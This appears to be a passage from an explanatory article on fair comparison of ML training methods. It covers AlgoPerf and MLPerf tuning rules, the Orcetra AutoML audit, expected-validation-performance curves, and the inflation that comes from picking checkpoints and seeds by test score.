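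DiLoCo had an advantage at small budgets, but its search space covered learning rates only from 0.0003 to 0.001, a factor of about three. NadamW's covered a factor of 500 and Muon's a factor of 1,000. Somebody had apparently already found roughly where DiLoCo's good settings were, which probably explains much of its 1% failure rate. So p in the formula above describes a method together with its search space, and an organiser who gives every method the same number of trials does not give them all the same chance of success.

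### AlgoPerf's external tuning rules

AlgoPerf has two contests with different tuning rules. It is run by a working group of MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Entrants submit code, and the organisers do all the scored runs on identical machines, so no entrant can exceed the tuning budget during scoring. In the first competition, each machine had eight graphics processors, according to MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* results page.

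One contest, *external tuning*, imitates someone with a few machines who tries several settings in parallel. It worked like this in the first competition:

1. The entrant submits the training code and a search space, or else a list of five ready-made configurations. The same space or list has to serve for all eight workloads.
2. For each workload, the organisers run five trials. They draw the configurations by quasirandom search, which spreads the points more evenly than pure chance would. Each trial trains the network until it reaches a target score or runs out of time.
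3. They keep the time of the fastest trial that reached the target. The other four trials cost the entrant nothing.
4. They do all of this five times with different seeds. Each repetition is a *study*.
5. The entry's time on the workload is the median of the five best times.

Suppose the best times in the five studies are 7 hours, 8 hours, 6.5 hours, 9 hours and "never". The median is 8 hours. If three studies end in "never", the median is infinite and the entry gets no credit for that workload. In the example above, a study finds a good setting for method A 67% of the time, so at least three of five studies succeed about 80% of the time and method A gets credit, while method B practically always gets credit.

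Under this rule, the eventual winner, the organisers' baseline and one other entry got no credit on an image workload with a network called ResNet-50, because each reached the target in at least one study but fewer than three. With a single study per entry, some of them might have got credit by luck.

AlgoPerf turns times into a score by comparing each entry with the fastest one. An entry that takes r times as long as the fastest earns (4 − r)/3 of a point on that workload. The fastest earns 1, an entry that takes twice as long earns 0.67, and one that takes four times as long earns nothing. The final score is the average over the workloads. (An entry also has to cope with modified versions of some workloads, or it loses its credit for the originals.)

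The search space must be the same for every workload, because otherwise an entrant could submit the best settings for each one and skip the tuning. Dahl and colleagues also prohibit code that identifies a workload from the shapes of its weights and looks up settings found in advance, though code may treat different types of layer differently. Only the batch size, the number of examples in each step, may differ by workload.

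The organisers originally planned to allow 20 trials per study, but saw that an entrant could then submit a list containing the best configuration for each of the eight workloads. Before the submission deadline, they cut the number to five, too few for a separate configuration for each workload. In their 2025 analysis, Kasimbeg and colleagues give cost as the main reason, and add that the cut made it harder to fit an entry to the particular workloads.

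If an entrant submits a list of exactly five configurations, every study runs the same five, so the repetitions measure only luck in training. If the entrant submits a search space instead, they also measure luck in the search.

### AlgoPerf's self-tuning rules

The other contest, *self-tuning*, simulates a user with one machine and no time for sweeps. Entrants provide no search space. The program either uses the same settings for every workload or adjusts its settings while it trains, and any time it spends on tuning counts as training time. The score again uses the median of five studies, but each study is a single run. In the first competition, the time limit was three times the limit for external tuning.

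An entry called NadamW Sequential ran three fixed configurations one after another, with the tuning time counted towards its result. On the workload that predicts clicks on adverts, it took 2.96 times the external-tuning time limit, while the organisers' baseline, which ran a single NadamW configuration, took 0.75 times the limit. On the translation workload, the figures were 2.36 and 0.84. The sequential entry scored 0.33 overall and the baseline 0.82. Under external tuning, the organisers would have run the three configurations as separate trials and counted only the fastest.

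### Results of the first competition

MLCommons received 18 entries from ten teams and could score 15 of them. Scoring took more than 4,000 training runs and about 49,000 hours on the eight-processor machines. External-tuning entries had shorter time limits but needed five times as many runs, so each took almost twice as many hours to score as a self-tuning entry.

Distributed Shampoo, from a team at Meta, won the external-tuning contest with a score of 0.78, against 0.57 for the organisers' baseline, a tuned NadamW. It adjusts groups of weights together, whereas AdamW scales each weight's adjustment separately. On average it trained 28% faster than the baseline. It won by doing well on almost all of the eight workloads, though it was the fastest entry on only two and took more than twice as long as the fastest on translation.

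Schedule Free AdamW won the self-tuning contest with a score of 0.85. It was the only self-tuning entry to beat the baseline, which scored 0.82, and it was about 8% faster than the baseline. It averages the weights over time instead of lowering the learning rate on a schedule.

Kasimbeg and colleagues then calculated that the self-tuning winner would have scored 0.48 in the external-tuning contest and come eighth, counting the baseline, which came sixth. Distributed Shampoo was about 24% faster than the self-tuning winner on the seven workloads that both could train. But the self-tuning winner was about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline on the seven workloads that those two could train, even though the baseline had five configurations to choose from in every study.

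The self-tuning winner was faster than the baseline but ranked below it, in eighth place. Going by the published times, it would have lost all its credit on two workloads because it took more than four times as long as the fastest entry on the modified versions of them. The speed comparison doesn't apply that rule. The rank therefore reflects unreliability on altered workloads as well as the disadvantage of not tuning. For someone with one machine, the speed comparison is probably more relevant.

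### Later changes to the rules

Whenever the winner of the self-tuning contest reached a target, it did so within the shorter external-tuning limit. Kasimbeg and colleagues therefore proposed in 2025 to cut the self-tuning limit to match. They also proposed running three studies instead of five, which would save 40% of the computation.

The organisers did part of this in AlgoPerf v1, the version behind the 2026 report, where the self-tuning limit is 1.5 times the external one. They also added a ninth workload, a language model, moved to newer machines with four processors, and ran three studies per entry. The 2026 results cover only the self-tuning contest. An updated Schedule Free AdamW won again, with a score of 0.57, and reached the target on six of nine workloads. None of the 13 entries reached the target on ResNet-50.

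### The Orcetra study

AlgoPerf's organisers control the machines and stop every run at the limit. Informal comparisons often rely on the programs to stop themselves. Zhang and Zhao audited a comparison of their own that worked this way.

Their program, Orcetra, is an AutoML tool, meaning it tries many models and settings on a dataset and returns the best one. They compared it with two established AutoML tools, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 public datasets with a limit of 60 seconds per dataset. Orcetra got the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%. The rest were ties. A significance test on the wins against FLAML gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵.

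But Orcetra checked the elapsed time only before it started training a model, so a model started in the 59th second could run for as long as it needed. Orcetra used a median of 120 seconds per dataset, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. It overran its budget on 78% of the datasets, and its longest run lasted 1,351 seconds.

Running four datasets at once on a machine with 20 processor cores widened the gap, because the jobs competed for the cores. FLAML and AutoGluon roughly kept to their time limits and tried fewer models, while Orcetra kept trying models and took longer.

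Orcetra also chose its model by test score, so its published result was the best of dozens of test scores, while the systems it was compared with chose their models using only training data.

They found a further problem while writing the paper. When they re-ran the 131 regression datasets to measure a new feature that combined several models, Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91. But Orcetra never selected the combined model, and its scores matched the first run on 117 of the datasets. Its wins rose because the machine was busier during the re-run and the rivals did worse. Merging the two result files would have given Orcetra an overall win rate of 61.2%.

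### What changed when they fixed it

Zhang and Zhao repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets. This time Orcetra chose its model on a validation set, retrained it on all the training data, and used the test set once. A separate program could shut the search down if it ran too far past the limit, and every tool got an equal, fixed share of the cores.

Orcetra's win rate on those 143 datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, against 28.0% for FLAML and 27.3% for AutoGluon. Head to head, Orcetra beat FLAML on 73 datasets and lost on 62, and beat AutoGluon on 68 and lost on 62. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

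To find out how much of the fall came from test-set selection, they scored the same searches on 104 datasets in two ways. Orcetra won 37.5% of the datasets when they picked each winner by test score, and 32.7% when they picked by validation score from the same trained models. The difference of 4.8 percentage points isolates the effect of test-set selection, because nothing else changed. They attribute most of the remaining 20 points or so to unequal computing time. FLAML, which was affected most by the crowded machine, went from winning 11.2% of the datasets to winning 28.0%.

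The figure for computing time is much less reliable than the one for test-set selection. It comes from subtraction, so it includes every other difference between the two experiments, including the choice of datasets. Under the corrected rules, Orcetra won 40.4% of the 104 datasets but only 34.3% of the 143. The figure also fits poorly with an earlier test that used a 30-second limit and ran one dataset at a time. Orcetra and FLAML used almost the same median time in that test, yet Orcetra won 78.4% of the datasets, so extra time can't explain most of that win rate. Test-set selection may have been worth more than 4.8 points in the original runs, because the re-run only partly reproduced the old selection rule.

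Even with the repaired limit, the search phase ran past 60 seconds on every dataset, with a median of 68 seconds and a maximum of 185.

### Small inflation, many flipped wins

Zhang and Zhao also measured selection inflation directly. For each of 58 classification datasets, they took the first K models Orcetra had tried and compared the best test score with the test score of the model the validation set would have picked. The gap averaged 0.11 accuracy points after 2 models, 0.13 after 10 and 0.27 after 80. The best-of-K formula gave a ceiling of 1.30 points, about five times the largest measured gap. They had assumed 40 models per search, but the median in the corrected runs was 16, which explains a little of the difference. Most of the difference probably comes from scoring every model on the same test rows.

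An average inflation of 0.27 points can move the win rate by almost 5 points because a small advantage can change the winner of many close comparisons. In the original results, Orcetra's median lead over its better rival on classification was only 0.10 accuracy points. A win counts the same whatever its margin, and Zhang and Zhao called a result a tie only if the scores matched to within a millionth. Picking by test score made no difference on two thirds of the datasets, but on one it was worth 3.25 points.

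They suggest using the formula as a screen. If a lead is smaller than the ceiling, nobody should trust it without a better experiment. Their paper ends with a checklist for short comparisons, roughly in order of cost:

1. Publish the time that each tool really used, next to the limit.
2. Publish the number of candidates that each search tried, so that readers can work out the ceiling on selection inflation.
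3. Follow the test data through the code and count how many times a test score feeds into a decision. They say the answer must be one.
4. Compare the lead with the noise in a single score. A tiny p-value over hundreds of datasets only means that the lead is consistent, and a bias is consistent too.
5. To measure the effect of a rule, record the results with and without it in the same run.
6. Enforce limits from outside the program, and give each job its own cores if several run at once.
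7. Choose a threshold for ties that matches the precision of the scores.

Item 1 would have immediately revealed Orcetra's extra minute. Item 3 could be stricter. If a program only reports its final test score, no decisions depend on test data.

The study covers one tool on one machine, with a single split of each dataset, and AutoGluon ran without one of its models, so the percentages won't carry over to other comparisons. Other comparisons could easily contain the same mistakes, though, because a results table without a time column looks the same whether or not the runs stayed within their time limits.

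### Methods that reward careful tuning

Developers of methods that need careful tuning can object that small budgets are unfair. Muon is the clearest case in the 2026 AlgoPerf sweep. With the best of 100 configurations for each workload, Muon scored 1.97 and NadamW scored 1.51. With one configuration for all workloads, NadamW was slightly ahead, by 0.99 to 0.93. Readers who can tune for each workload would not see Muon's main strength in a comparison that allows no tuning.

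The gap between Muon tuned separately for each workload and Muon with a single configuration is probably a bit smaller than measured. The separate-tuning score averages the best of 100 noisy results on each of nine workloads. The single-configuration score involves only one such choice, so luck inflates it less. Still, Muon has a large lead over NadamW when both are tuned separately, and both optimizers had 100 tries on every workload.

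The objection is a good reason to publish results at several budgets, which need not require extra training. Kasimbeg and colleagues did this by repeatedly drawing random subsets of the 100 finished runs and averaging the best score for each subset size. Readers can then look up the result for their own budget. In 2025 the AlgoPerf organisers also urged anyone publishing a new training algorithm to include a search space and a tuning procedure, ideally one that adapts to the user's budget.

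### Tuning that happens before submission

A tuning budget only covers runs made after an entry is submitted. Dahl and colleagues let entrants hard-code a default setting, even one found with a search that used a lot of compute, as long as they use it for every workload. They reason that a setting that works on all the workloads at once has some hope of working on new ones. The top two external-tuning entries in the first competition both used a list of five configurations instead of a search space. The scores don't show how many runs it took to find those lists.

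This earlier tuning can matter more than the engineering. In the 2026 round, a Muon entry in PyTorch scored 0.42, and the organisers investigated why it beat the JAX version. With the JAX version's settings, the same PyTorch code scored 0.31. The main improvement to the code, sharing Muon's extra arithmetic among the processors, raised the score by only 0.02 to 0.04.

An entry named AdEMAMix came second in that round. Its new component was meant to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the workloads last between 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so it was barely active. The organisers had in effect scored AdamW with very good settings. An AdEMAMix entry with the new component working came 12th.

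Organisers can reduce the advantage of earlier tuning by tuning the baseline with the same effort. In the first AlgoPerf competition, the organisers tuned a separate baseline for each contest, and only one self-tuning entry beat its baseline. But the workloads are public, and a team with a large cluster can train on them as often as it likes before the deadline. A limit of five trials doesn't prevent this, so the organisers also need tasks that nobody could have tuned on.

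## Declaring settings before the scored run

A tuning budget limits how many settings an entrant may try, but an entrant who keeps to it can still pick the settings after seeing the scores, use different ones on each task without saying so, or publish a result that nobody else can run. To prevent this, organisers ask entrants to submit a declaration, a record of their code, settings and data, before the scored run. If the new optimizer does worse than AdamW on the test photographs, and its inventor lowers the weight decay and tries again, anyone can see from the declaration that the second result came from different settings.

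### What to declare

For the comparison with AdamW, each side would declare:

- The exact version of the code, usually as a commit hash (an identifier for one saved state of a program). A list of settings doesn't define a run. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, give the example of momentum, a running total of past adjustments. The Caffe library multiplies each adjustment by the learning rate before adding it to the total, while PyTorch multiplies the whole total at each step. If the learning rate drops tenfold, PyTorch's steps shrink at once and Caffe's shrink gradually, so identical settings give different networks.
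- The search space, and the value of everything held constant. Otherwise an entrant can redraw the space around whichever settings won. The same space should serve every task, as in AlgoPerf.
- The seeds, or a rule for generating them, so that nobody can run 50 seeds and declare a favourite. For MLPerf's inference benchmarks, which time networks that are already trained, the organisers hand out the seeds a week before the deadline, according to the 2024 version of the submission rules from MLCommons.
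- The number of trials, including abandoned ones. Readers need it to judge how much luck the best score contains.
- The stopping rule, including how often the program checks the network's score. If a run ends when the score first reaches a target, frequent checks give a noisy score more chances to touch it.
- The data, down to which examples and in what order. For a benchmark built on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, MLCommons names the 256 files of training text and scores every run on the same first 1,024 validation sequences, unshuffled.

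Published papers have often left out the details that matter most for judging a comparison. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) checked 50 random papers from EMNLP 2018, a language technology conference. Of these, 74% reported at least some of the winning settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the bounds of the search.

### MLPerf's Closed division

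MLPerf Training, which MLCommons also runs, measures how long a computer system takes to train a network to a target quality. MLCommons (2026) released the v6.0 results in June. The benchmark compares hardware and software, so its organisers want every entrant to do the same learning and differ only in speed.

In the Closed division, entrants follow a reference implementation, a plain program that defines the model and the training procedure. They may rewrite it for their own machines, but the mathematics, starting weights, optimizer and data order must stay equivalent. They may change only a few hyperparameters, which for Llama 3.1 8B are batch size, learning rate and warm-up length. MLCommons (2026) allows the same three for GPT-OSS 20B, a language model added in v6.0.

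The list of settings that entrants may tune has to include batch size, because a system with thousands of chips needs large batches to use them fully. Larger batches usually require more training in total. In MLPerf's first round, ResNet-50 reached its target after about 64 passes through the data with batches of 4,000 images, but could need more than 80 with batches of 16,000. The learning rate then has to change to suit the batch size. Mattson and colleagues kept the rest of the list short to avoid penalising entrants without the resources for a big search.

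The organisers also limit the values. MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide for people who write reference implementations, requires a rule for each tunable setting, such as "any positive integer" or a fixed grid. For a benchmark modelled on the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3, MLCommons (2026) set a minimum batch size of 15,000, partly to prevent "hero runs" on tiny batches that nobody would use in production. It also tied the learning rate to the batch size:

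learning rate = 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ × √(batch size / 16,384).

Quadrupling the batch therefore doubles the learning rate.

MLPerf entrants do the scored runs on their own machines and submit the logs with the code. Like AlgoPerf's entrants, they can tune on the public task beforehand, so they can still choose settings by score before declaring them. Unequal tuning is limited mainly because there is so little to tune. Under the scoring rule, entrants also run most benchmarks ten times, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest, so one lucky run gains them very little.

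### Reference convergence points

Even three free settings can change how quickly a network learns, as can a mistake or an unapproved change in the rewritten code. The organisers therefore publish reference convergence points, which record how many training examples the reference implementation takes to reach the target at a given batch size. Under the guide for reference implementations, these points should cover at least three batch sizes and use at least twice as many seeds as an entrant has to run. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reference took about 162,000 examples with batches of 16 and 346,000 with batches of 128.

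A program then compares each entry with the reference at the same batch size and fails any entry that needed too few examples to converge. GitHub user psyhtest posted the output from one failure in *Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs* (reference convergence points). At a batch size of 32, twenty reference runs had needed 215,040 examples on average. The program allowed a speed-up of 4.2%, which put the minimum at 206,333, but the entry averaged 180,576.

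The entry was 34,000 examples below the reference mean, a gap too large for luck to explain. The reference runs had a standard deviation of about 12,000 examples, so an average of ten runs would typically be off by about 3,800. More likely, the entry had better settings than the reference. Psyhtest suggested that either the entrant slow its training, for instance by lengthening the warm-up towards the reference's value, or Nvidia submit new reference points.

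Slowing down a network that learns well makes sense when comparing machines, because an entrant shouldn't win by finding a better learning-rate warm-up. The same rule would defeat the purpose of comparing AdamW with the new optimizer, because the inventor is trying to make networks learn from fewer examples.

According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* page, the organisers also adjust published times. If a result needed fewer passes over the data than the reference, they normalise its time to the expected number of passes. If an entry took 95 minutes and 190,000 examples where the reference would need 200,000, the table would list it at about 100 minutes.

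### Hyperparameter borrowing

MLPerf also lets entrants copy each other's settings after the deadline. Under the 2024 rules, everyone submits code and results on a Friday, and a summary of the results goes out half an hour later. The review then runs for about three weeks. On the Monday of the third week, entrants must declare which settings they intend to borrow, and the final code is due two days later. According to Mattson and colleagues, a borrower may adopt a rival's hyperparameters for a benchmark and resubmit, but may not change anything else in its hardware or software.

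Borrowing settings improved several entries in the first two rounds. The settings carried over between different processor types, number formats and software libraries, usually when the two systems were of similar size.

Letting entrants reuse each other's declared settings breaks the usual rule against choosing settings after seeing scores. It probably does little harm, because every entrant can choose from the same settings. It also makes a large private search less valuable, since rivals can use whatever it finds. An entrant with a system far larger than anyone else's benefits less, because no one else has tested settings at that scale.

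### The Open division

Open entrants use the same dataset and quality measure as the reference but may change the model, the optimizer and the data processing. They still have to submit their source code. MLCommons publishes their results in a separate table because a fast time could come from a better chip, a better model or better tuning, and readers can't tell which from the time alone.

Someone with a new optimizer would have to enter the Open division, since the Closed division permits only listed optimizers. But an Open result wouldn't settle whether the optimizer beats AdamW. To test that, the organiser has to fix everything except the optimizer and its tuning, as AlgoPerf does.

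### Reporting the search instead of restricting it

Most research papers have no organiser who can set limits. Dodge and colleagues propose that researchers report more about the search they ran, including the number of trials and the score a reader should expect from a smaller search, which they call *expected validation performance*. Kasimbeg and colleagues estimated the same kind of figure by drawing random subsets of finished runs. If the researcher used random search, a formula gives the expected score directly.

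Suppose a researcher has run N random trials. Let F(v) be the share of them that scored v or less, and F⁻(v) the share that scored strictly less than v. The best of n new trials is at most v only if all n are at most v, which has probability F(v)ⁿ. The probability that the best is exactly v is therefore F(v)ⁿ − F⁻(v)ⁿ, and the expected best score is

E[best of n] ≈ Σ v · [F(v)ⁿ − F⁻(v)ⁿ],

with the sum running over the scores that occurred.

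Two invented methods have five trials each. Method A's scores vary little (78, 79, 80, 81 and 82), while Method B's vary widely (60, 70, 78, 82 and 86). For n = 2, the top score gets a weight of 1² − 0.8² = 0.36, the next gets 0.8² − 0.6² = 0.28, and so on.

| Trials the reader can afford | Method A, expected best | Method B, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 75.2 |
| 2 | 80.8 | 80.3 |
| 3 | 81.2 | 82.5 |
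| 5 | 81.6 | 84.3 |

A paper that published only the best scores would show B beating A by 86 to 82. The table shows that A is the better choice for a reader who can run only one or two trials.

Dodge and colleagues found real comparisons in which the better model changed with the number of tuning trials. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression, a simple classifier, and a convolutional neural network (CNN) on rating the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale. The CNN's best score was higher, 40.5% against 39.8%, but logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten trials. Counting trials also favors the CNN because it ignores training time, which was 39 seconds for the CNN on a graphics processor and 1.6 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor.

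A second experiment measured the budget in time. An earlier paper had concluded that researchers who reuse ELMo, a pretrained language model, for a new task should freeze its weights instead of training them further. That held for budgets of roughly six hours to a day. With ten days, further training was better, and with under two hours, GloVe, an older method that needs less compute, beat both.

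The same curves can give a rough idea of how hard someone else tuned. For SciTail, a dataset of science questions, Dodge and colleagues counted how many random trials each model needed before its expected score matched the published one. The simplest baseline needed about two trials, and the model that the SciTail paper proposed needed about 20. With more trials, the baselines also beat their published scores by a good margin. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, matching the published score took about 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor, and the original paper did not mention such a search. These are loose estimates, because Dodge and colleagues had to guess the search spaces, and a researcher who tunes by hand may need fewer trials.

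### How far to trust the curve

The formula tends to give figures that are a little low. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed this bias in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* and offered an unbiased replacement. In the table above, Method B's best score in five trials was 86, which is an unbiased estimate of the expected best of five. The formula gives 84.3 because it averages the best score over samples of five drawn with replacement from those trials, and some samples miss the 86.

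But the unbiased estimate depends heavily on one lucky trial, so it varies more from search to search. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators by how often they led to the wrong choice between two models. The two biased estimators led to the fewest wrong choices. The original formula is therefore defensible for ranking methods, though it is a poor guide to the exact score to expect from a large search.

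The formula assumes independent trials, so it doesn't apply to adaptive search. The curve also doesn't remove the advantage of a well-chosen search space, such as DiLoCo's in the AlgoPerf sweep.

Dodge and colleagues point out that a comparison can still be valid when one method gets more tuning trials than the other. If a method with 20 trials beats one with 1,500, giving the winner more trials won't overturn the result. But if the method with 1,500 trials wins, the extra trials may be the reason.

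### Fixed settings can pick the winner

Whoever writes the reference implementation also decides which methods it suits. In MLPerf's first round, Closed entrants could not use LARS, an optimizer designed for very large batches. The organisers allowed it for ResNet-50 in the second round, six months later. On the same hardware, the best times for 16-chip systems improved by 1.3 times on average, and the number of chips used for the fastest results grew 5.5 times. Mattson and colleagues think much of this came from better software, but they attribute part of it to rule changes such as allowing LARS, so the first round's rules had probably held back the largest systems.

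The working groups review the lists before each round for this reason. A small contest could get some of the same benefit by letting each side declare its own settings, as long as both have the same budget and deadline.

### Checking a declaration

MLPerf's first check is automatic. A program reads the logs and compares each setting with the rules. Hong, in *llama 3.1 405b compliance checker issue*, a report from the University of Florida, describes a run that failed because of a single training step. In that benchmark, the length of the learning-rate decay follows from the batch size and the warm-up:

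⌈1,200,000 × 1,152 / 1,008⌉ − 9,143 = 1,362,286 steps.

The log recorded 1,362,287 steps. A one-step difference in 1.4 million can't have affected the training, and Hong suspected a rounding problem in the logging. The program is strict, but it checks only what the entrant's own code wrote to the log.

People therefore have to read the code as well. Competitors have the expertise to find violations and a motive to look for them, and each entrant must review at least one other entry. An objection must cite the lines of code and the rule they allegedly break. A committee that includes the entrants rules on objections, by vote if necessary, and can require an entry to be fixed, moved to the Open division or withdrawn. Members may vote on objections to their own entries, because the rules rely on a "balance of interests" among competitors.

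The review committee may waive a problem that changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the order of the entries. After publication, the threshold for non-compliance is a 5% loss of performance once the entrant fixes the fault. Results on most benchmarks are also accurate only to within about 5%, so a lead of 2% or 3% in an MLPerf table is weak evidence that one system is faster.

The number of trials is the hardest item to check. The code shows the settings but not how many others the entrant tried, and the logs cover only the runs the entrant chose to submit. An organiser who retrains from the declared settings can check whether the result reproduces, but can't detect undeclared trials this way.

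## Choosing the checkpoint, the seed and the final submission

An entrant can declare every trial and still choose from far more scores than there are trials. Each trial produces many checkpoints, the entrant can repeat it with many seeds, and a competition may accept dozens of entries from one team. Picking the best of these is a sweep, even if no other setting changes.

### Ten checkpoints from one run

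Suppose the new optimizer's network has stopped improving by the end of training. The researcher saves the last ten checkpoints and scores each one on the test photographs. All ten are equally good on average, but their scores fluctuate independently, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The last checkpoint's score is as likely to be too low as too high. The best of ten independent normal scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so reporting the best instead of the last adds

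1.54 × 0.3 ≈ 0.46 points.

Saving 100 checkpoints over the same stretch would add about 0.75 points to the score without any further training. If AdamW's score comes from its last checkpoint, the new optimizer scores higher by this margin on average even when the two optimizers are identical.

The scores of real checkpoints are correlated, because the weights change little from one checkpoint to the next. With a correlation of 0.5, the 0.46-point gain shrinks to 0.33 points, and with a correlation of 0.9 it shrinks to 0.15. Some of the fluctuation may also reflect small but real differences between checkpoints. If half of the variance were real, about half of the gain would reappear on new photographs, and the rest would be selection inflation.

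### Four rules for checkpoints

Organisers can use several rules to avoid choosing a checkpoint, seed or final submission by test score, but each rule has a drawback, and entrants can game it.

| Rule | Cost | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint, at a step fixed in advance | A run that gets worse near the end keeps its bad score | Try many training lengths, then declare the best one |
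| Best on validation data | Labelled examples that the network can't learn from, and a scoring pass for every checkpoint | Use validation data that overlaps with the test data |
| Average of several checkpoints | Memory for the extra copies | Try several ways of averaging and report the best |
| First to reach a target | Frequent scoring during the run | Score more often |

The last checkpoint is a reasonable choice if the learning rate falls smoothly to almost zero. Dahl and colleagues expect the best result of such a run to come at or near the end. The rule works poorly for methods whose networks start to memorise the training data halfway through.

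Choosing the checkpoint by validation score makes those runs usable. An entrant who then retrains on all the labelled data has no validation set left for choosing a checkpoint, and usually reuses the number of training steps that worked the first time.

An organiser can average the scores of the last ten checkpoints, which cuts the noise in the example from 0.3 points to about 0.1. An entrant can average the checkpoints' weights and submit the resulting network. Neither approach adds selection inflation, because nobody picks a winner. But weight averaging also changes the method, and it doesn't always help. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) and two classmates tried two kinds of weight averaging on a small language model that trains in under 90 seconds. Neither kind beat the existing learning-rate schedule, which other people had spent a long time tuning by hand.

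The first-to-target rule is the easiest to game. Suppose a network's true score is one standard deviation short of the target. A single check passes by luck 16% of the time, and at least one of ten independent checks passes 82% of the time. Dahl and colleagues reduced this problem in their 2023 design for AlgoPerf by using two datasets. The first trial to reach the validation target wins the sweep, but its official time is how long it took to reach a separate target on the test set.

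### Training code that keeps the best epoch

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and many programs save a checkpoint after each one. Fregonara and colleagues collected published code that picks the best epoch, or the best run, on the same data used for the paper's reported results. Besides the PyTorch example, their list includes the code for RoBERTa, a widely used language model. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes RTE, MRPC and CoLA, that code keeps only the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the validation split, and the reported score comes from the same split.

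The training code for three image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, labels the validation set "test" in its printed messages. BERT's developers ran several random restarts on the smaller GLUE tasks and kept the run that scored best on the validation set. This is legitimate if the chosen run is then scored on GLUE's hidden test labels, but it inflates the result if people compare validation scores.

Fregonara and colleagues were looking for cases, not taking a random sample, so we can't estimate from these examples what share of papers have the fault. But the examples show that it isn't limited to careless beginners. A researcher who starts from one of these programs picks up the habit without choosing to. The organisers of GLUE and ImageNet also contributed to the problem by keeping the test labels private.

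### DomainBed and the choice of selection rule

Choosing a model by validation score works when the validation data resemble the test data. In domain generalisation, researchers deliberately make the two differ. For example, they might train a network on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then test it on sketches.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test bed called DomainBed for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, with 20 random trials for each algorithm and each held-out source. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, in case one algorithm won because its random search got lucky. This took 45,900 networks. They then chose among the trials by three different rules:

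- *Training-source validation.* Set aside part of each training source, pool these parts, and pick the network that scores best on them.
- *Leave one source out.* For each configuration, train with one training source missing, score the network on that source, and repeat for each source in turn. Pick the configuration with the best average and retrain it on all the training sources.
- *Test-source validation.* Pick the network that scores best on validation data from the test source itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark.

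They allowed the oracle 20 evaluations on the test source, one for each configuration. They trained every network for a fixed number of steps and scored only the final checkpoint, since choosing a checkpoint by its oracle score would have required many more evaluations.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of two algorithms. ERM (empirical risk minimisation) is ordinary training on all the sources pooled. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) is designed to learn features that predict the answer in the same way in every source. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colours correlate with the answer, but the correlation changes from source to source.

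| Selection rule | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-source validation | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Leave one source out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Test-source validation | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM was level with ordinary training under the first rule and almost 12 points ahead under the third. The search had found good IRM networks, but selecting on validation data from the training sources missed them, probably because networks that relied on colour also scored well on that data. Over all seven datasets, IRM was a point behind under the first rule and slightly ahead under the third.

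A researcher who compared IRM under the third rule with ERM under the first would report a gain of 2.2 points, nearly all of it from the change of rule. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied the same rule to every algorithm, none beat ERM by more than a point on average, whichever rule they used.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that, under training-source validation, checkpoints with high validation accuracy often did badly on the test source, so DomainBed may underrate many methods. This is a fair objection about what IRM could do if somebody solved the selection problem, but it doesn't help a user today, who can't find the good network without labelled data from the new source.

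### Seeds

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds and otherwise identical settings, at 30 seconds a run. The average accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% with the worst seed to 90.83% with the best, a gap of 1.82 points.

The largest of 10,000 normally distributed scores should be about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 90.9%. The best score is close to that, so chance can explain it without assuming that a few seeds are special.

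In a second experiment, Picard used 500 seeds and trained for twice as long. Accuracy stopped rising after about 25 epochs, but the spread between seeds stayed as wide as before. Picard also fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each, and the best seed beat the worst by 0.4 to 0.5 points. Picard notes that computer-vision researchers widely treat half a point on ImageNet as significant.

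The ImageNet figure probably understates the effect of the seed, because every run of a network started from the same pretrained weights except in the last layer. The CIFAR-10 figure may overstate it for current work, because Picard's networks were about as accurate as good ones from 2016, and Picard expects better-trained networks to vary less.

Researchers can search for lucky seeds without meaning to. Each time they change the code and train again, the score also shifts by chance, and they keep the change if the score goes up. After 50 changes that have no real effect, they may well have a better score and mistake some of those changes for improvements.

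Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that people should tune the seed like any other hyperparameter. That makes sense for someone choosing one good network on validation data, but comparing methods is different. Bethard found risky uses of seeds in more than half of 85 recent papers on language technology. These included fixing a single seed so that others could replicate the result, and varying only the seed to produce a distribution of scores for comparing methods. A single seed may happen to suit one method, and varying only the seed leaves out chance variation from the data split and the tuning, which Bouthillier and colleagues also want researchers to measure.

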